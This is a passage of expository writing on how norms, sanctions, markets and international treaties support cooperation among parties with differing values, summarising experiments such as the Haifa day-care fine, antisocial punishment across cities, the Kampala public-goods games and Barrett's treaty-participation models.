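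Both explanations fit the counts of late pickups, and Gneezy and Rustichini say that they cannot rule out either. Only the second involves a price driving out a norm. In the first, the fine failed because it was milder than what parents had feared, whether or not they had ever felt guilty.

Another of their experiments gives some support to the second explanation. They paid people 60 shekels to take part and then asked them 50 questions from an intelligence test. Those who were promised another tenth of a shekel for each correct answer did worse than those who were promised nothing extra. The tiny payment may have led people to see answering well as badly paid work rather than as an obligation.

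The day-care result has limits. The fine was less than a babysitter charged for an hour, and Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a large enough fine would have reduced lateness. They also observed parents for only four weeks after the fine ended. Questionnaires have not reproduced the result. Online respondents who imagined a similar situation expected to be late less often under a fine, and they returned to their earlier answers once it was removed. People may misjudge what they would do, but the questionnaire answers are a reason for caution about a study of ten centres in one part of one city.

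### Mice and other moral tests

Markets might weaken norms even if nobody imposes a fine. The economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech tested this in 2013 by letting people choose between money and the life of a mouse. Improbable Research's *Experimentally kill a mouse in/for/because of the market* (2013) quotes their summary. About 46 percent of people who decided alone let the mouse die for 10 euros or less. In another version, a buyer and a seller could share 20 euros if they agreed on a price, but the mouse died if they traded. About 72 percent of people in this version were willing to let it die for 10 euros or less, as were about 76 percent in a market with several buyers and sellers.

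Trading made little difference when the goods were morally neutral. In the University of Bonn release *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013), Falk attributes the result partly to an excuse available to traders in large markets: "If I don't buy or sell now, someone else will."

The experiment does not isolate the effect of markets well. The two people in a trade can share the blame for it, but people can also share blame without trading. The traders also had ten rounds in which to give in, while those who decided alone chose once. Nobody could pay to save a mouse, whereas Coase's farmer could pay to have a steer removed. Breyer and Weimann (2014) go further and argue that the results support the opposite conclusion about markets and morals.

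In *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) collected 45 experimental designs to reduce the risk of relying on one. A separate research team produced each design, choosing how to create competition and how to test moral conduct. About half the designs tested whether people would cheat or deceive, and most of the others measured donations to charity or generosity to other participants. Huber and colleagues randomly assigned 18,123 people recruited online to the designs, about 400 to each.

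On average, competition made conduct slightly worse, by 0.086 of a standard deviation in the standardised analysis. If conduct follows a bell curve and one person is picked at random from each condition, the person who did not compete will behave better about 52 times in a hundred.

Results differed between designs far more than chance would explain. The true effect varied between designs with a standard deviation of about 0.17, twice the average effect. If the effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve conduct in about three designs in ten. The half of the designs that the teams rated higher gave no clear evidence of an average effect in either direction.

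This is much better evidence than a single experiment with mice, and it suggests a small effect that depends heavily on circumstances. It does not measure the effect of markets as such, because people can compete for a prize without buying or selling anything. A short online task also cannot show how years of trading affect someone's habits.

### When sanctions and markets go with cooperation

Other experiments suggest that penalties can strengthen cooperation. In *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions* (2006), Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach let 84 people choose between two groups in each of 30 rounds. Members of both groups could contribute to a common fund, but each earned more by letting the others contribute. In one group, members could also reward one another, or give up one token to take three away from another member.

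At first only about a third of the participants chose the group with sanctions. By the end more than nine in ten had moved there, and they contributed nearly everything they could. Contributions in the other group fell almost to nothing. Participants could join without liking punishment, because they could see that members of the group with sanctions were earning more. Most newcomers soon contributed as much as the others.

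The penalties came from fellow members who had seen what each person contributed, so this is better evidence about norms than about courts. It also shows what can happen when people are free to leave, whereas parents in Haifa could not easily move their children to another centre in response to a fine, and parties to a national law or a treaty may have no other group to join.

Joseph Henrich and colleagues (2010), in *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment*, looked at what might be the long-term effect of markets. They ran three games in 15 populations, including foragers in Tanzania, wage workers in Ghana and people in rural Missouri. In the simplest game, a player divided a sum of money with an anonymous member of the same community, who had to accept whatever the player offered. Henrich and colleagues measured a household's exposure to markets by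 how much of its food it bought rather than grew, hunted or gathered.

People in communities that bought more of their food made more equal offers. Those who belonged to a world religion also tended to offer more. The first finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that markets generally make people selfish, but it doesn't prove that markets make them fair. Communities where people already treat strangers well may find it easier to trade, or a third factor, such as schooling or a history of strong government, could encourage both fairness and trade.

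Falk and Szech could still be right about the mice. In Henrich's game, the person who might lose was the other player, and people who trade for a living have good reason to learn to treat partners fairly. The mouse was not part of the bargain and could not refuse to deal with anyone again. Markets may teach people to be fair to those they trade with while doing little for others whom the trade harms.

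### A price or a condemnation

*Prices and Sanctions* (1984), by the legal scholar Robert Cooter, distinguishes a price, which people pay for permission to do something, from a sanction, which they suffer for doing what is forbidden. An hour's parking and a small parking ticket may both cost $5, but only the ticket implies that the driver did wrong. The Haifa centres called their charge a fine, yet parents may have treated it as a price because it was small, appeared on the monthly bill and came with no reproach.

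The restraint game shows when this matters. Suppose A gains 1 by pushing ahead but would feel guilt worth 1.2, so it holds back without any penalty. The authorities then add an expected penalty of 0.5. If A sees the penalty as a price and loses its guilt entirely, it pushes ahead for a net gain of 0.5. If half the guilt remains, guilt and penalty total 1.1, and A still holds back. If A sees the penalty as a condemnation and keeps all its guilt, they total 1.7.

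A penalty of more than 1 deters A even if A no longer feels any guilt. The danger is therefore greatest when a norm already works fairly well and the penalty is too small to deter A on its own. The danger is smaller when there is little guilt to lose, which may be true of many companies. Even a large penalty does harm if it destroys the norm, because A will then go ahead whenever it expects to escape detection.

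Who chooses the penalty may matter as well. The small fine in Tyran and Feld's experiment worked only when the group had voted for it. People may more readily see a fine as a statement of what they expect of one another when they have chosen it themselves. Parties with divergent values are less likely to agree on those expectations, and a party that thinks its conduct is right may treat even a harsh penalty as a business expense.

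A larger version of the Haifa study could test these explanations against one another. Researchers could randomly assign a hundred or more centres to one of five notices:

- The centre offers care after four o'clock for a fee of 10 shekels.
- Lateness is unfair to the teachers, and the centre will fine late parents 10 shekels.
- The centre will fine late parents 10 shekels, and repeated lateness may cost a child the place.
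- Lateness is unfair to the teachers, with no mention of money.
- The closing time is four o'clock, with no mention of lateness.

If parents came late in Haifa because they learned that the owner was lenient, the warning about losing a place should prevent the increase, and calling the charge a fee or a fine should make little difference. If they came late because the fine removed their guilt, lateness should rise most under the notice that offers care for a fee, and much less under the one that calls lateness unfair. The researchers should also ask parents what they expect the centre to do if they are late and how guilty they would feel, and keep counting late arrivals for several months after the charges end. Even a clear answer would need to be tested again on firms, whose managers may feel less guilt and have lawyers to tell them exactly what a breach will cost.

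## How much agreement on values coordination needs

A fine can shame a parent for being late only if she thinks lateness is wrong. Parties with divergent values may share few such judgments, and theorists dispute how many they need to share. Parsons thought a stable society needs common ultimate values. Others think it is enough for people to support the same rules for different moral reasons, to accept the same result without agreeing on the reasons, or to expect that fighting would not be worth it. Experiments support some of the less demanding answers, but they also show that a disagreement over ten cents can stop people from settling on a common choice.

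### The same rules for different reasons

In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, John Rawls (1987) argued against basing a free society on shared ultimate values, because people with basic liberties will go on disagreeing about religion and the purpose of life, and a government could keep them to one doctrine only by oppression. He hoped they could still agree on a "political conception of justice", meaning moral principles for a society's main institutions that don't depend on any one religion or philosophy.

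In Rawls's example, three people with different outlooks support the same political principles. A religious believer supports basic liberties because her faith teaches toleration. A follower of Kant or Mill supports them because he values autonomy or individuality in every part of life. A third person has no such general philosophy, but thinks that political values normally outweigh whatever conflicts with them. Rawls called this an overlapping consensus because all three support the principles for their own moral reasons.

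People also need a way to tell whether an institution lives up to the principles they agree on. Two people who both believe in fair trials will struggle to agree on whether a trial was fair if one trusts fingerprints and the other trusts oracles. Rawls thought that agreement on justice would be "worthless" without shared rules for assessing evidence, and he suggested relying on common sense and uncontroversial science.

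Rawls thought an overlapping consensus could arise in societies with a long democratic tradition, whose citizens already think of one another as free and equal, but he did not claim that it is always possible. He required less agreement on values than Parsons did, but still a great deal.

### The same result, with the reasons left open

Sunstein (1994) pointed out in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* that people disagree about justice as well as religion, and that many distrust abstract principles altogether. Judges still have to decide cases, often quickly. He thought they do this through "incompletely theorized agreements", in which people accept a result and a modest reason for it without settling the deeper question.

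People can pass a law protecting endangered species without agreeing on the reason for it. Some may feel a duty to nature, some may want stable ecosystems, and others may think an obscure plant might yield a medicine. People can likewise agree on a speed limit of 60 miles an hour, and that a particular driver broke it, without agreeing on a theory of punishment.

Sunstein quotes the judge Stephen Breyer on why the commission that wrote sentencing guidelines relied on history instead of working out from scratch what each crime deserved. Breyer said that good arguments pointed in opposite directions. He invited doubters to rank all crimes by how much punishment they deserve, then see whether their friends' lists matched.

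People can also agree on a general phrase while disagreeing about what it requires. American legislators have told agencies to write rules that are "feasible" or "reasonable", and the drafters of new constitutions in Eastern Europe adopted broad clauses that soon caused disputes over their meaning. Such wording helps a law pass, but it leaves the hard decisions to officials who took no part in the deal.

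Agreement on a result can break down in a new case if people agreed for different reasons. Suppose scientists discover that a protected beetle does nothing for its ecosystem and has no medical use. People who wanted medicines or stable ecosystems lose their reason to protect it, but people who feel a duty to nature still have theirs. Sunstein recommends turning to a more abstract principle only when a case requires it. Doing so here would reopen the argument the parties had avoided.

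### A truce

A modus vivendi is an arrangement that each party keeps because it expects to do worse by breaking it. Rawls compared it to a treaty between two states with opposed aims. Each state keeps the treaty as long as doing so serves its interests, including its interest in a reputation for keeping treaties, but is ready to pursue its goals at the other's expense if conditions change.

Rawls thought such truces were unstable because the balance of power can shift. Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century both held that a ruler must uphold the true religion and suppress heresy. They might tolerate each other while neither could win, but whichever side became dominant would stop doing so. In an overlapping consensus, a group that gained power would keep tolerating the others because it believed toleration was right.

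In the repeated restraint game, a truce can end when one party grows stronger. Between equals, restraint is worthwhile if *d*, the weight each puts on the next round, is at least 1/3. Suppose A becomes so strong that it gets 2.5 instead of 1 when both push ahead. A then loses only 0.5 in each later round by breaking the truce, so *d* must be at least 2/3. If A gets 3 or more when both push ahead, it will break the truce however patient it is, unless something else, such as a moral commitment, restrains it. If pushing ahead feels to A like a loss of 1.5, A gets only 2.5 by exploiting B, which is less than the 3 it gets when both hold back.

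Basu (2021), in *Cooperative Capacities of the Rational*, replies that self-interested citizens can keep a democracy stable even when power shifts. She draws on models in which parties respect democratic rules only because it is in their interest, including Weingast's work on why citizens join to resist a ruler. Suppose a party gets 4 for each term in office and 1 for each term out of it, while a civil war would give each side 2 a term. A party that has just lost an election can fight, or it can accept 1 now and hope to win later. If it values the next term at nine tenths of the present one, it should accept defeat as long as it has at least about a 37 percent chance of winning each later election. It can therefore become much less likely to win than its rival before it prefers to fight.

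The stronger side may be harder to satisfy. Suppose the party in office could cancel the next election and expect a payoff of 3.5 per term from the war that followed. It would hold the election only if it expected to win at least five out of six elections. So a truce can survive a shift in power, but only if its terms give the stronger party about as much as it could take by force. This is a weaker guarantee than Rawls wanted, especially for the party that has become weak.

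Basu notes that Rawls expected an overlapping consensus to develop out of a truce, so the two are not strict alternatives.

Other philosophers doubt that consensus is any more durable. Basu cites Dauenhauer's argument that an overlapping consensus is unstable, and Gray and McCabe's complaint that it leaves too little room for different values. In *The Fragility of Consensus* (2015), John Thrasher and Kevin Vallier argue that Rawls's citizens need assurance that others remain committed to the shared principles, and that public debate in a diverse society cannot reliably provide that assurance.

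The philosopher Gerald Gaus proposed a less demanding test in *The Order of Public Reason* (2011). Each person only has to prefer a rule to having no common rule on the matter, even if people disagree about which rule is best. Suppose three neighbours assign the following values to two noise curfews and a total ban on noise, where having no rule is worth 0 to each of them.

| | First neighbour | Second neighbour | Third neighbour |
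|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet after 10 p.m. | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Quiet after midnight | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| No noise at any time | 8 | 3 | −2 |

The third neighbour would rather have no rule than a total ban, so the ban fails the test. Both curfews pass, and Gaus expected custom to settle on one of the acceptable rules. His test requires much less agreement than an overlapping consensus. But if parties judge rules by their own advantage, the test gives a veto to anyone strong enough to do well without a rule.

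### A ten-cent disagreement

When everyone can accept several rules, the parties are in the common-rule game and must still pick one. Schelling's focal points might help, but in his New York example nobody minded where they met. *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2008) tested what happens when each player slightly prefers one option.

Crawford and colleagues asked people to imagine playing a game with a University of Chicago student they could not contact. Each player would choose either the famous Sears Tower or a little-known building nearby, and they would win money only if they chose the same one. When the prize was $100 each, about nine in ten chose the tower, so two randomly chosen players would match about 82 percent of the time. In another version, one player would get $101 and the other $100 if they matched at one building, with the amounts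 swapped at the other. Only about six in ten then chose the tower, and the chance of a match fell to about 52 percent, barely better than if both players had tossed coins.

The result was similar with real money and two options labelled X and Y. When a match paid each player $5, 76 percent chose X and the expected rate of matches was 64 percent. The rate fell to 38 percent when a match on one option paid one player $5.10 and the other $5, and a match on the other option reversed those amounts. Most players chose the option that paid their partner more, so they often failed to match. When the difference was $1 or $5, most chose the option that paid them more, and players matched a little less than half the time.

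Raising the stakes does not seem to help people coordinate when their payoffs are unequal. *Stake size and the power of focal points in coordination games* reports that larger prizes led more people to choose the focal point only when the payoffs were equal.

These players could not talk, and nobody told them what to do. In McAdams and Nadler's experiment, a pointer did guide players even though one earned $2 and the other nothing. The pointer probably worked better because it recommended a particular outcome, whereas a label leaves each player unsure whether the other will follow the label or the money. Parties who prefer different outcomes may therefore gain more from an explicit announcement than parties who are indifferent.

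### Neighbours in Kampala

Researchers have often found that ethnically mixed communities provide fewer public goods, such as clean drains and safe streets. One explanation is that the groups want different things, and another is that people find it harder to hold members of other groups to a bargain. *Why Does Ethnic Diversity Undermine Public Goods Provision?* (Habyarimana, Humphreys and colleagues, 2007) tests both explanations in a poor and very mixed part of Kampala, Uganda, where residents largely had to organise rubbish collection, drainage and security themselves.

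The researchers recruited 300 residents at random. In surveys, the ethnic groups did not differ systematically in which services they wanted first or how they wanted them provided. Participants also anonymously divided 1,000 shillings, about a day's income, among themselves and two people whose photographs they could see. On average they gave 230 shillings to each person, and no more to members of their own group than to others.

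When the recipients could also see the participants, those who had always made the most selfish choice in another version of the game gave 23 to 52 shillings more to someone from their own group. They seem to have worried about what such a person would think or do, although nobody could retaliate within the game.

They also had reason to think that their own group could find them. The researchers gave 148 participants the name, photograph and home parish of strangers and offered up to 20,000 shillings for finding them. Participants found 43 percent of the strangers from their own group and 28 percent of those from other groups.

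Finally, pairs of participants played a restraint game. Each could keep 1,000 shillings or put them into a joint project, which grew by half before the two players shared it equally. Contributing cost a player 250 shillings whatever the other did. Overall, 56 percent contributed, and players were 18 percentage points more likely to do so with someone from their own group. The researchers then added an enforcer, who could pay 500 shillings to wipe out either player's earnings. Contributions rose to 62 percent, and players no longer contributed more with members of their own group.

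This is encouraging for law, because the enforcement was far from perfect. Enforcers punished about a third of the players who kept their money, but also about a sixth of those who contributed. If these rates did not depend on what the partner did, the average payoffs in shillings were:

| | Partner contributes | Partner keeps the money |
|---|---|---|
| **Player contributes** | 1,250 | 625 |
| **Player keeps the money** | 1,167 | 667 |

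A player still earns more by keeping the money if the partner keeps it, but earns more by contributing if the partner contributes. A player who knew these rates should contribute if there is at least a one-in-three chance that the partner will. Even an enforcer who often punished the wrong person could therefore make cooperation worthwhile for people who moderately trust each other.

However, the less selfish enforcers punished 58 percent of non-contributors when all three people belonged to the same group, and only 35 percent otherwise. The experiment also does not show that an enforcer can overcome a conflict of values, because residents wanted much the same services. Habyarimana and colleagues had surveyed them on matters they cared about, which were not necessarily the matters most likely to divide the groups.

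### Who deserves punishment

In Kampala, enforcers punished people who kept their money twice as often as those who contributed. People elsewhere do not always distinguish so clearly between the two. For *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter ran the same experiment with 1,120 university students in 16 cities. Students in groups of four received 20 tokens each and decided how many to put into a group project. Every token in the project paid 0.4 to each member, so a contributor lost 0.6 of a token for each one put in, while the other three gained 1.2 between them. If everyone contributed everything, each ended up with 32 tokens, compared with 20 if nobody contributed.

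Groups played ten rounds without punishment and ten with it. Members could punish someone anonymously by paying one token to deduct three from that person. The table shows the average contribution in six of the cities.

| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Chengdu | 8.0 | 13.9 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
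| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

In Boston, students mostly punished people who had contributed less than they had. In Muscat and Athens, many also punished people who had contributed as much or more, which Herrmann and colleagues call antisocial punishment. Students tended to contribute less in cities with more antisocial punishment. Allowing punishment clearly or probably raised contributions in 11 of the 16 cities and made no significant difference in the other five.

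Revenge seems to explain much of this. Students who had lost tokens to punishment in one round tended to punish high contributors more in the next, presumably because they suspected high contributors of having punished them. This qualifies the result of Gürerk and colleagues, whose participants largely moved to the group that allowed punishment. Sanctions attract people and help them cooperate if the punishment falls mainly on free riders.

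Antisocial punishment was milder in countries with a stronger rule of law, and in those whose citizens more strongly condemned tax evasion and fare dodging. Good courts may make people less inclined to take revenge, or people who rarely take revenge may find it easier to build good courts. The economist Herbert Gintis also linked low levels of antisocial punishment to democracy. National Geographic's *Punishing slackers and do-gooders* gives China as a counterexample, since it scores poorly on measures of democracy but had relatively little antisocial punishment.

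The students could cooperate if they roughly agreed on who deserved punishment, even without a common philosophy. A low contributor who thinks a high contributor is showing off, or is probably the person who punished him last time, will spend his tokens punishing the wrong person. The anonymity of the game made this worse because nobody could explain a punishment or answer for it, whereas the cattlemen of Shasta County could tell a neighbour what he had done wrong.

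### When a payment offends

The tree owner's refusal to sell at any price was a problem for Coase's argument, but the offer did no harm. Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues tested whether such an offer could make matters worse, in *Sacred Bounds on Rational Resolution of Violent Political Conflict* (2007). They asked about 600 Israeli settlers and more than 1,200 Palestinian refugees and students to react to hypothetical peace deals. Each deal required the participants' own side to give up something many of them held sacred, such as the settlers' claim to the West Bank or the refugees' right to return to their former homes.

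Each participant saw one of three versions of the deal, assigned at random. The first was the basic deal. The second added a benefit for the participant's side, such as money or a life free of violence. In the third, the opposing side also gave up something it held sacred. Participants who did not regard the issue as sacred were less opposed to the deal when it included the added benefit. But those who did regard it as sacred reacted to the benefit with more anger and more support for violence. A painful concession from the other side softened their opposition, although it brought them no money.

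These were reactions to imaginary deals, and people may behave differently when a government signs a real one. Still, the reactions suggest that Hayek's traders, who can ignore each other's purposes, are a poor model for some conflicts. People may see a payment as a bribe even when the person offering it considers it compensation.

*What Sustains Wars*, a later paper on the will to fight, reaches a similar conclusion about committed fighters. It quotes the head of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, who told Atran and the political scientist Robert Axelrod in 2009 that he would never accept Israel's existence. According to the paper, trying to buy off such people could backfire, although calculation may also play a large part in struggles over power and resources.

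Most people on either side may be easier to satisfy. *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict* used representative samples of Israelis and Palestinians to compare 256 possible deals. Both groups preferred 55 of them to the status quo. The deals they liked best combined practical benefits, such as freedom of movement and the release of prisoners, with unrestricted access to holy sites and recognition of Israel as a nation state for the Jewish people. Practical benefits may offend less when they are part of the settlement and don't look like compensation for giving up something sacred. Neither study tested that explanation directly.

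### Which disagreements each mechanism tolerates

Norms can work when people disagree widely about purposes, as in Shasta County, but they require much closer agreement about who has broken the rule. The students in Athens all wanted more tokens, yet their punishments did not help them earn more.

Law can work when people disagree about reasons, as Sunstein's examples show, and even when they disagree about which conduct is wrong, provided they accept the same judge. Hadfield and Weingast's patient buyers accept a common judge despite such disagreement only in a model, but the Kampala experiment provides some evidence that a third-party enforcer can make up for weak ties between groups. Hanson's proposal to rely on law instead of shared values therefore looks reasonable where an enforcer exists and the parties accept its authority.

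Markets can work despite wider differences in what people want than norms or law can, but traders have to agree that the thing is for sale. When one side considers it sacred, a concession in kind may succeed where money fails.

None of the four studies tested firms or states. Their participants were students, residents of one city, settlers and refugees, who played for small sums or answered hypothetical questions. Some of the results probably carry over better than others. Firms and governments can talk before they choose, so a ten-cent difference should not stop them from coordinating, as it did strangers who could not talk. They can also hire experts to establish who broke a rule, although each side's experts may blame the other. Governments may hold some things sacred, such as territory, and take offence at a generous offer for them, but it is less clear that a company would.

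The Kampala result is the hardest to apply to states because the enforcer in Kampala could wipe out either player's earnings, and neither player could do anything to the enforcer. The United States and China might prefer a common rule to none even if they want different things from AI, but they have no comparable enforcer.

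## Coordination with no authority above the parties

Political scientists say that states live in anarchy, meaning that no government stands above them, not that there is disorder. Anarchy weakens norms the least, because norms never depended on officials. International law still has treaties and courts, but a state that wins its case must usually rely on its own reprisals and those of its friends to enforce the ruling. States can trade and pay one another for restraint, but a buyer that doesn't get what it paid for can do little except stop paying.

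### Rules without a ruler

The Australian scholar Hedley Bull argued in *The Anarchical Society* (1977) that states form a society even though no authority stands above them. They regard themselves as bound by common rules and share institutions such as diplomacy, international law and the balance of power. Bull's definition also mentions common values, but his argument needs only modest ones. He thought every society needs some limit on violence, some assurance that promises will be kept and some stability of possession. A communist government and a capitalist one can want all of these while hoping for each other's downfall. During the Cold War, such governments exchanged ambassadors and signed treaties.

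Hobbes thought that people without a sovereign live in constant fear of violent death. Bull replied that states can manage with less protection than individuals need. Anyone can kill a person in their sleep, but destroying a large state takes longer, and its people can farm and trade even when it is on bad terms with its neighbours. Nuclear weapons weaken this argument. Bull also doubted that the rules would hold as well once most states no longer shared the European culture in which they had developed.

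Scholars disagree about how much such rules change what states do. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) assume that states tend to keep their treaties. They admit that nobody can prove this, since it is unclear how to weigh Iraq's respect for its borders with Turkey and Jordan against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait, but they give reasons to expect it. Officials don't have time to recalculate the value of every treaty, so they follow existing rules unless a colleague persuades them to break one. A state also need not sign a treaty that harms its interests, and it may discover new interests while negotiating. Chayes and Chayes think that violations usually result from problems such as an unclear text or a lack of means, rather than a deliberate decision to cheat. They therefore doubt that sanctions, which are costly and rarely used, do much to improve compliance.

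One of their own examples shows that counting kept promises isn't enough to tell whether an agreement works. Members of the International Whaling Commission complied fully with its quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, argue that states keep many treaties because the treaties require little more than the states would have done anyway. The SALT II treaty of 1979, for example, limited American and Soviet missile launchers and bombers but allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. Downs and colleagues call a treaty deep if it requires a large change in behaviour. In their model, two states would each charge tariffs of 100 percent without a treaty. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to uphold a tariff cut of 5 percent.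 Deeper cuts need longer retaliation, and even permanent retaliation cannot uphold a cut of more than about 37 percent.

When a treaty has required more, some states have cheated on purpose. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s limited the size of warships, and Japan's cruiser *Atago* exceeded its announced size by 20 percent. Trade agreements became deeper partly because enforcement became stronger. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, states used authorised retaliation only once. Its successor, the World Trade Organization, approved retaliation automatically unless every member objected. But in December 2019 the organisation's appeal body stopped working because the United States had blocked new appointments, so a state that lost a case could stall the ruling by appealing.

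Part of Chayes and Chayes's earlier argument still holds despite this criticism. Retaliation does not help a government that lacks the staff or money to carry out a treaty. Downs and colleagues also dismiss the deep arms treaties of the late 1980s and early 1990s too quickly, on the ground that the Soviet system was collapsing. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the two sides destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles before the Soviet Union dissolved. The treaty set no penalties, but it let each side inspect the other's bases, and either could have rearmed if it caught the other cheating. Downs and colleagues seem right about treaties that resemble the restraint game, but Chayes and Chayes better describe treaties closer to the common-rule game.

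### Why the fourth state leaves

Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, treats joining a treaty as a separate problem from complying with it, because a state that keeps every treaty it signs can still refuse to sign one. He finds that the difficulty of getting states to join limits cooperation even if every member keeps its commitments.

Suppose cutting its pollution costs a state 5 and gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 2. A state that cuts alone loses 3. If ten states all cut, each gets 20 in benefits and pays 5, for a net gain of 15.

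Suppose also that the members of a treaty choose what is best for them as a group, while outsiders keep polluting. Two members would each get 4 and pay 5, so they would keep polluting too. Three members would each get 6 and pay 5, so they would cut their pollution. The table shows what happens when one member leaves and the rest decide again.

| Members | Each member's net gain | Gain to a member that leaves |
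|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 8 |
| 10 | 15 | 18 |

If one of three members leaves, the other two stop cutting and the leaver gets 0 instead of 1, so all three stay. If one of four leaves, the other three still gain by cutting, so they continue, and the leaver gets 6 without cutting. The fourth state therefore leaves or never joins.

The stable number of members is the smallest whole number above the cost divided by the benefit. Here that ratio is 5/2, so the stable number is three, regardless of how many states there are. With 10 states, the treaty produces a total gain of 45 out of a possible 150, or 30 percent. With 100 states, it produces 585 out of a possible 19,500, or 3 percent.

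The members might threaten to abandon the treaty if anyone left, but in a treaty of ten nobody should believe this threat, because the nine remaining members would each give up a gain of 13 by carrying it out. The threat of permanent retaliation in the repeated game has the same problem, because after a breach all the parties would do better by agreeing to start again.

Barrett considers a milder punishment, in which the offender must cut its pollution for one period while the others don't. Each of the others then gets 2. In a treaty of three, they are willing to impose this punishment, since full cooperation would give them only 1. In a treaty of four, full cooperation would give them 3, so they would rather forgive the offender at once. A state that expects forgiveness has no reason to comply, so the limit is again three.

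Larger treaties can hold in this model, but mainly when they achieve little. If cutting pollution cost each state 19 instead of 5, all ten would join, because 19/2 is just below 10, but each would gain only 1.

Real treaties are larger than this example might suggest. Harstad notes in *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions* that the average international environmental agreement includes 25 countries and that more than three quarters include more than five. Downs and colleagues would suspect that many of these agreements are shallow. Barrett's model also leaves out partial cuts, differences between states, and other ways to attract members, such as access to trade.

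### Penalties for staying out

Treaty members can change the result by refusing to trade with outsiders. In the pollution example, suppose an outsider loses 0.8 for each member that stops trading with it.

| Members already in the treaty | Outsider's gain without a trade penalty | Outsider's gain with a trade penalty | Gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 3.6 | 3 |
| 4 | 8 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 9 | 18 | 10.8 | 15 |

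A fourth state still has no reason to join, but a fifth does, and so does every state after it. The treaty could therefore take effect only once five states have ratified it. After that, the penalty would lead the rest to join and stay. States no longer face a restraint game, since each wants to join as long as enough others do.

The calculation leaves out what members lose by giving up trade. If they lose a lot, they may quietly keep trading with outsiders, and the penalty will stop working. A trade ban is more believable when members want it for their own protection, for instance to stop polluting factories from moving abroad and undercutting factories at home.

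### Haggling over a lasting deal

States also have to agree on terms before they can keep them. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that most attempts at cooperation involve both kinds of game. The states first choose among several possible deals, as in the common-rule game, and then are tempted to break the one they chose, as in the repeated game. Patience helps with the second problem but can make the first worse.

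In one of Fearon's examples, two states can choose between two deals. Compared with no deal, each state gains 6 a year from the deal it prefers and 5 from the other. If it discounts the future by 10 percent a year, getting its preferred deal permanently is worth 10 more today than getting the other. Each year of deadlock, it forgoes the 5 it could have had by accepting the other deal. Holding out is worthwhile if the rival gives way after two years on average. If both states hold out on those odds, they wait a year on average and have a 63 percent chance of agreeing within the first year.

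If the states discount the future by only 5 percent, the better terms are worth an extra 20, so a state will hold out even if its rival takes an average of four years to give way. The average wait for agreement doubles to two years, and the chance of agreement in the first year falls to 39 percent.

These are the slowest of the possible outcomes in Fearon's model. States can often split the difference as well, though he notes that bargaining theory does not establish whether this removes the delay. His general point still matters for treaty design, because strong enforcement makes a deal last and so gives states more reason to hold out for better terms. A treaty that expires after a few years may be easier to agree on, because a state that accepts poor terms will not have to live with them for long.

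Fearon's argument also explains why historians of negotiations often find governments arguing about terms rather than worrying about cheating. Governments seldom negotiate seriously over a treaty they expect to be unenforceable, so there are few such negotiations to study.

### A cliff at a known distance

States might not need to punish one another if breaking a rule would bring disaster on all of them. Barrett argues in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that the threat of disaster can then enforce an agreement, provided that avoiding the disaster is valuable enough.

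*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested this idea with 400 students in groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to ten chips that cost 10 cents each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip contributed paid each member of the group 5 cents. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Before contributing, each student proposed a group target and pledged a contribution, but neither was binding.

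In some groups, the students did not know the size of the loss, which could be anything from €10 to €20. In others, they did not know the threshold, which could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips. A spinning wheel determined these amounts after the students had contributed.

| What students did not know | Average chips per group | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 150.9 | 8 of 10 |
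| Size of the loss | 155.5 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold | 77.2 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 79.9 | 0 of 10 |

The prices explain the difference. Suppose a student knows that the threshold is 150 and expects the other nine to contribute 135 chips. Contributing the last 15 chips costs her €6 and keeps her from losing €15, so she contributes them. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each extra chip within that range reduces the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That reduction is worth 15 cents to her, and every chip also pays her 5 cents. Once she has used up her cheap chips, she won't spend €1 on another to gain 20 cents, even though the ten students together would gain €2.

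Students who did not know the threshold proposed higher targets than those who did. They pledged nearly 16 chips each on average but contributed about half of that.

The same arithmetic predicts how precisely a group needs to know the threshold. If the threshold lies within a range of 10 chips, an extra chip is worth €1.55 to the student who buys it, which is more than it costs. If the range is 20 chips, the extra chip is worth only €0.80. Barrett and Dannenberg's *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* tested a prediction of this kind. Four groups in ten avoided the loss when the threshold lay between 145 and 155, but none did when it lay between 140 and 160 or within a wider range.

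Real negotiators can watch one another over time and may learn more as they go. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, gave groups of six people ten rounds to contribute toward a shared threshold. Nine in ten groups reached the threshold when they knew it was $120, but three in ten contributed that much when they knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. When a warning halfway through narrowed the range to between $108 and $132, seven in ten contributed $120. With only ten groups in each condition, the improvement from three to seven could be due to chance.

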